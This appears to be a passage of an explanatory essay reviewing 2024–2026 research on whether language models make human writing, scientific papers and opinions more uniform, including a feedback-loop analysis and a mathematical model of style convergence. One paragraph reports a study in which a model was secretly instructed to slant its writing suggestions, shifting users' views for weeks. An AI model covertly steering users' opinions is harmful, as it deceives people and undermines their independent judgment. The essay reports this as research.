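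The comparison with search has two weaknesses. First, the study measures how much variety a crowd could find rather than how much its members read. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, and if most searchers open the first result, they share a source just as chatbot users do. Second, the study counts false claims along with true ones, so a source could score higher by containing more errors. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity needs to be considered together with accuracy and relevance.

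The range also depends on whose knowledge it includes. For topics tied to eight countries outside the United States, the researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none.

### Scientific papers and personal essays

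A narrow range of answers affects what people write only if they use the answers. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) examined nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026. They found no AI writing in dissertations filed before 2023, but found some in 29% of those filed in 2026. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

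Papers also seem to be growing more alike. A study of more than 400,000 papers in the Web of Science database found that after ChatGPT's release, authors each published more papers, and the papers became more similar in content and style. Nature described the study in a September 2026 feature, which Liu (2026) summarizes in *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. (A different Liu wrote *The Alignment Tax*.)

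Close matches could become more common simply because there are more papers for each new one to resemble. *More of the same?* (2026) describes this explanation as unlikely for a similar trend in two other databases, where a growing share of papers contained passages close in meaning to recent work. The largest increase coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, but the paper suggests that these tools sped up an existing trend. It leaves separating the causes to later work.

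*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about using timing to attribute homogenization to AI. It tracks the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two papers at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began three conferences too early for ChatGPT to have caused it, and it disappeared in the year when AI use should have been most common.

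*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that, in a test based on scientists' own papers, no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, which states that an effect does not exist. In a separate analysis of 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, null claims fell sharply after ChatGPT's release and the range of ideas narrowed. The fall in null claims is better evidence of the models' influence than a general rise in similarity, because it matches a specific gap in what models propose. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in publishing could have contributed. Models with reasoning also explored a wider range of hypotheses than those without it, so newer tools may have a weaker effect.

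Texts can become more alike in style without becoming more alike in content. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Dehghani (2025) reports on three studies with more than 880,000 texts. When models rewrote texts, they kept the core content but reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, which compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, the variety of words rose while the variety of ideas fell.

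Some of the convergence in style is small or useful. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) finds that papers from other countries moved closer to American usage after ChatGPT's release, but by only 0.2% to 0.5%, depending on the field. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) finds that non-native English speakers made fewer grammatical errors and wrote more readable abstracts. Correcting such errors makes papers more alike without removing any ideas.

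### Suggestions that change what people write and think

In a study described by Liu, Indian and American participants wrote with AI autocomplete suggestions. Writing became more alike within each country, and the Indians' wording also moved closer to the Americans'. Descriptions of traditions such as the festival of Diwali became bland and generic. The convergence was partly towards American habits, and a single similarity score for all participants would not show that direction.

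Liu also describes work presented by Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, on whether a model's suggestions can change opinions. Researchers secretly instructed a model to favor or oppose social media, then let people write with its help. The slant affected what people wrote and, in surveys weeks later, still affected their views on social media and on other issues, including the death penalty.

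People's views can change without becoming less varied. Suppose three people rate social media 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If a slanted model raises every rating by 1, the results are 3, 6 and 9, and people differ as much as before. If each person instead moves a third of the way towards the model's rating of 8, the results are 4, 6 and 8, and the range shrinks from 6 points to 4. People move in the model's direction in both cases, so evidence of that movement alone doesn't show a loss of variety. A popular model with one slant could push the whole public the same way, but many models with different slants might not.

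### The feedback argument

Many researchers fear that these effects will reinforce one another. In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) describe a loop in which models favor common patterns, people absorb them, and the patterns return to human discourse. In the full version of the argument, later models then learn from the resulting text. Some of these steps are supported by much more evidence than others.

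| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People put model text into their own work | Measured, for example in dissertations |
| Different people's work becomes more alike | Measured in experiments; in published papers, mostly a matter of timing |
| The habit outlasts the use of the model | Measured in a few small studies |
| Later models learn from the changed writing | Plausible, but its effect on them is unmeasured |
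| Those models give a narrower range of answers | Found in artificial loops; most newer models that Wright and colleagues tested had a wider range |
| The whole loop repeats and narrows society's knowledge | Only modeled |

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, a small study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), the ideas of students who had used ChatGPT were still more alike a month later than those of other students. People who never use a model could also pick up its habits from those who do. Sourati told the University of Southern California's Dornsife college that nonusers may feel pressure to express themselves like everyone else.

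Later models already learn directly from earlier ones, as the Think version of Olmo 3 did. The argument about society concerns a less direct route, through writing that people have selected and edited, which could preserve more variety.

Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which software repeatedly turned text into an image and the image back into text. Variety collapsed even though nobody had designed the system to reduce it. This shows that repeated conversion can lose information, but artificial loops like this one leave out people, who keep adding material in real life.

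Newer models produce a wider range of claims than older ones, which is evidence against a feedback loop in which AI text in the training data is already narrowing every generation. But developers have changed much else between generations, and other improvements could hide a harmful effect of that text.

### When the loop removes variety

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe the loop mathematically. They represent a writer's style as a set of probabilities, such as how often the writer chooses "however" over "but". In one version, the writer adjusts these habits after each use of the model:

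new habit = (1 − α) × old habit + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred habit + λ × model's habit]

The number α sets how fast the writer adapts, and λ sets how strongly the writer conforms to the model. If the model never changes, the writer eventually settles at:

final habit = (1 − λ) × preferred habit + λ × model's habit

Suppose one writer chooses "however" 80% of the time, another chooses it 20% of the time, and the model starts at 90%. The table gives the final habits when λ is 0.5. The last column gives the chance that the two writers choose the same word on a given occasion.

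| Model | First writer | Second writer | Gap | Same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 32% |
| Shared, never changes | 85% | 55% | 30 points | 54% |
| Shared, retrained on both writers equally | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 46% |
| Personal, retrained only on its own user | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 32% |

The shared model halves the difference between the writers but can't remove it while they keep some of their own preferences. If both conform completely (λ = 1) to the unchanging model, they end up at 90%.

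Retraining the shared model does not narrow the gap further. It moves the model from 90% to 50%, the average of the two preferences, so feedback alone doesn't have to cause a collapse. But Thejaswi and colleagues assume that a retrained model reproduces the average style of its users. Preference tuning can instead exaggerate a model's most common answers. If tuning pushed the shared model to "however" 100% of the time, the writers would settle at 90% and 60%. The gap would still be 30 points, but the two writers would choose the same word 58% of the time.

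The gap and the match rate can differ because Thejaswi and colleagues define diversity as the difference between people's habits. If every writer used "however" half the time, this measure would be zero, but two writers would still choose different words half the time. So a loss of linguistic diversity in this sense is not the same as a rise in collisions.

Personal models preserve both writers' habits in the example because each model learns to imitate its own user. Some difference can remain even if the writers conform completely and have no fixed preferences. If each writer and their model move halfway towards each other at every step, the writers end up at about 87% and 67%. But if the personal models also learn even a little from the whole population, such writers eventually converge in the equations. Personalization therefore preserves variety only if people keep some preferences of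 their own or the models learn only from their own users.

Personalization may preserve differences between people while making each person more predictable. CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* reports that computational social scientist Sandra Matz thinks AI tends to stick to safe options within a user's preferences and nudges people towards conventional choices. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) favors a different safeguard, variety among models. This would help less if models from different companies kept giving similar answers.

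In Thejaswi and colleagues' mathematical model, writers also choose how much to conform. Conforming makes their text clearer and more acceptable to readers, but writers may ignore the value that a distinctive style has for others, so they can conform more than is best for the group. All these results come from proofs and simulations about style, and the researchers did not fit the equations to real writers. Beliefs may behave differently because people can check them against the world.

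### Reasons to expect less narrowing

Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, doubts that culture will become uniform. According to Liu, Acerbi points to the history of globalization, during which some broad measures of variety, such as the number of languages, fell while new cultures kept emerging on a smaller scale. On this view, counting only what disappears overstates the loss of variety.

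People also want to be distinctive. According to Liu, a growing number avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI so that others won't mistake their writing for a machine's. This avoidance would lower λ in the equations above. It might also help explain why shared phrasing at CHI fell in 2026, although a single year is weak evidence and nobody has tested that explanation.

Shared answers can also improve what people know. Suppose a thousand people working alone would each answer medical questions correctly 70% of the time. If they all use a model that gives everyone the same answer and is right 90% of the time, the average number who are wrong on each question falls from 300 to 100. But on one question in ten, all thousand are wrong, and nobody has a different answer that might reveal the mistake. The model is still better for someone who needs an answer today, though for a scientific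 field that relies on disagreement to find its errors, losing the different answers could matter more than the gain in accuracy.

Wanting to be distinctive may not prevent this kind of agreement, because people can avoid only the similarities they notice. A college applicant can remove every phrase that sounds like a chatbot and still submit the same idea as thousands of others. Moon and colleagues found that wording became more varied while ideas became less varied. This would fit the pattern, though it doesn't show that applicants were trying to hide their use of AI.
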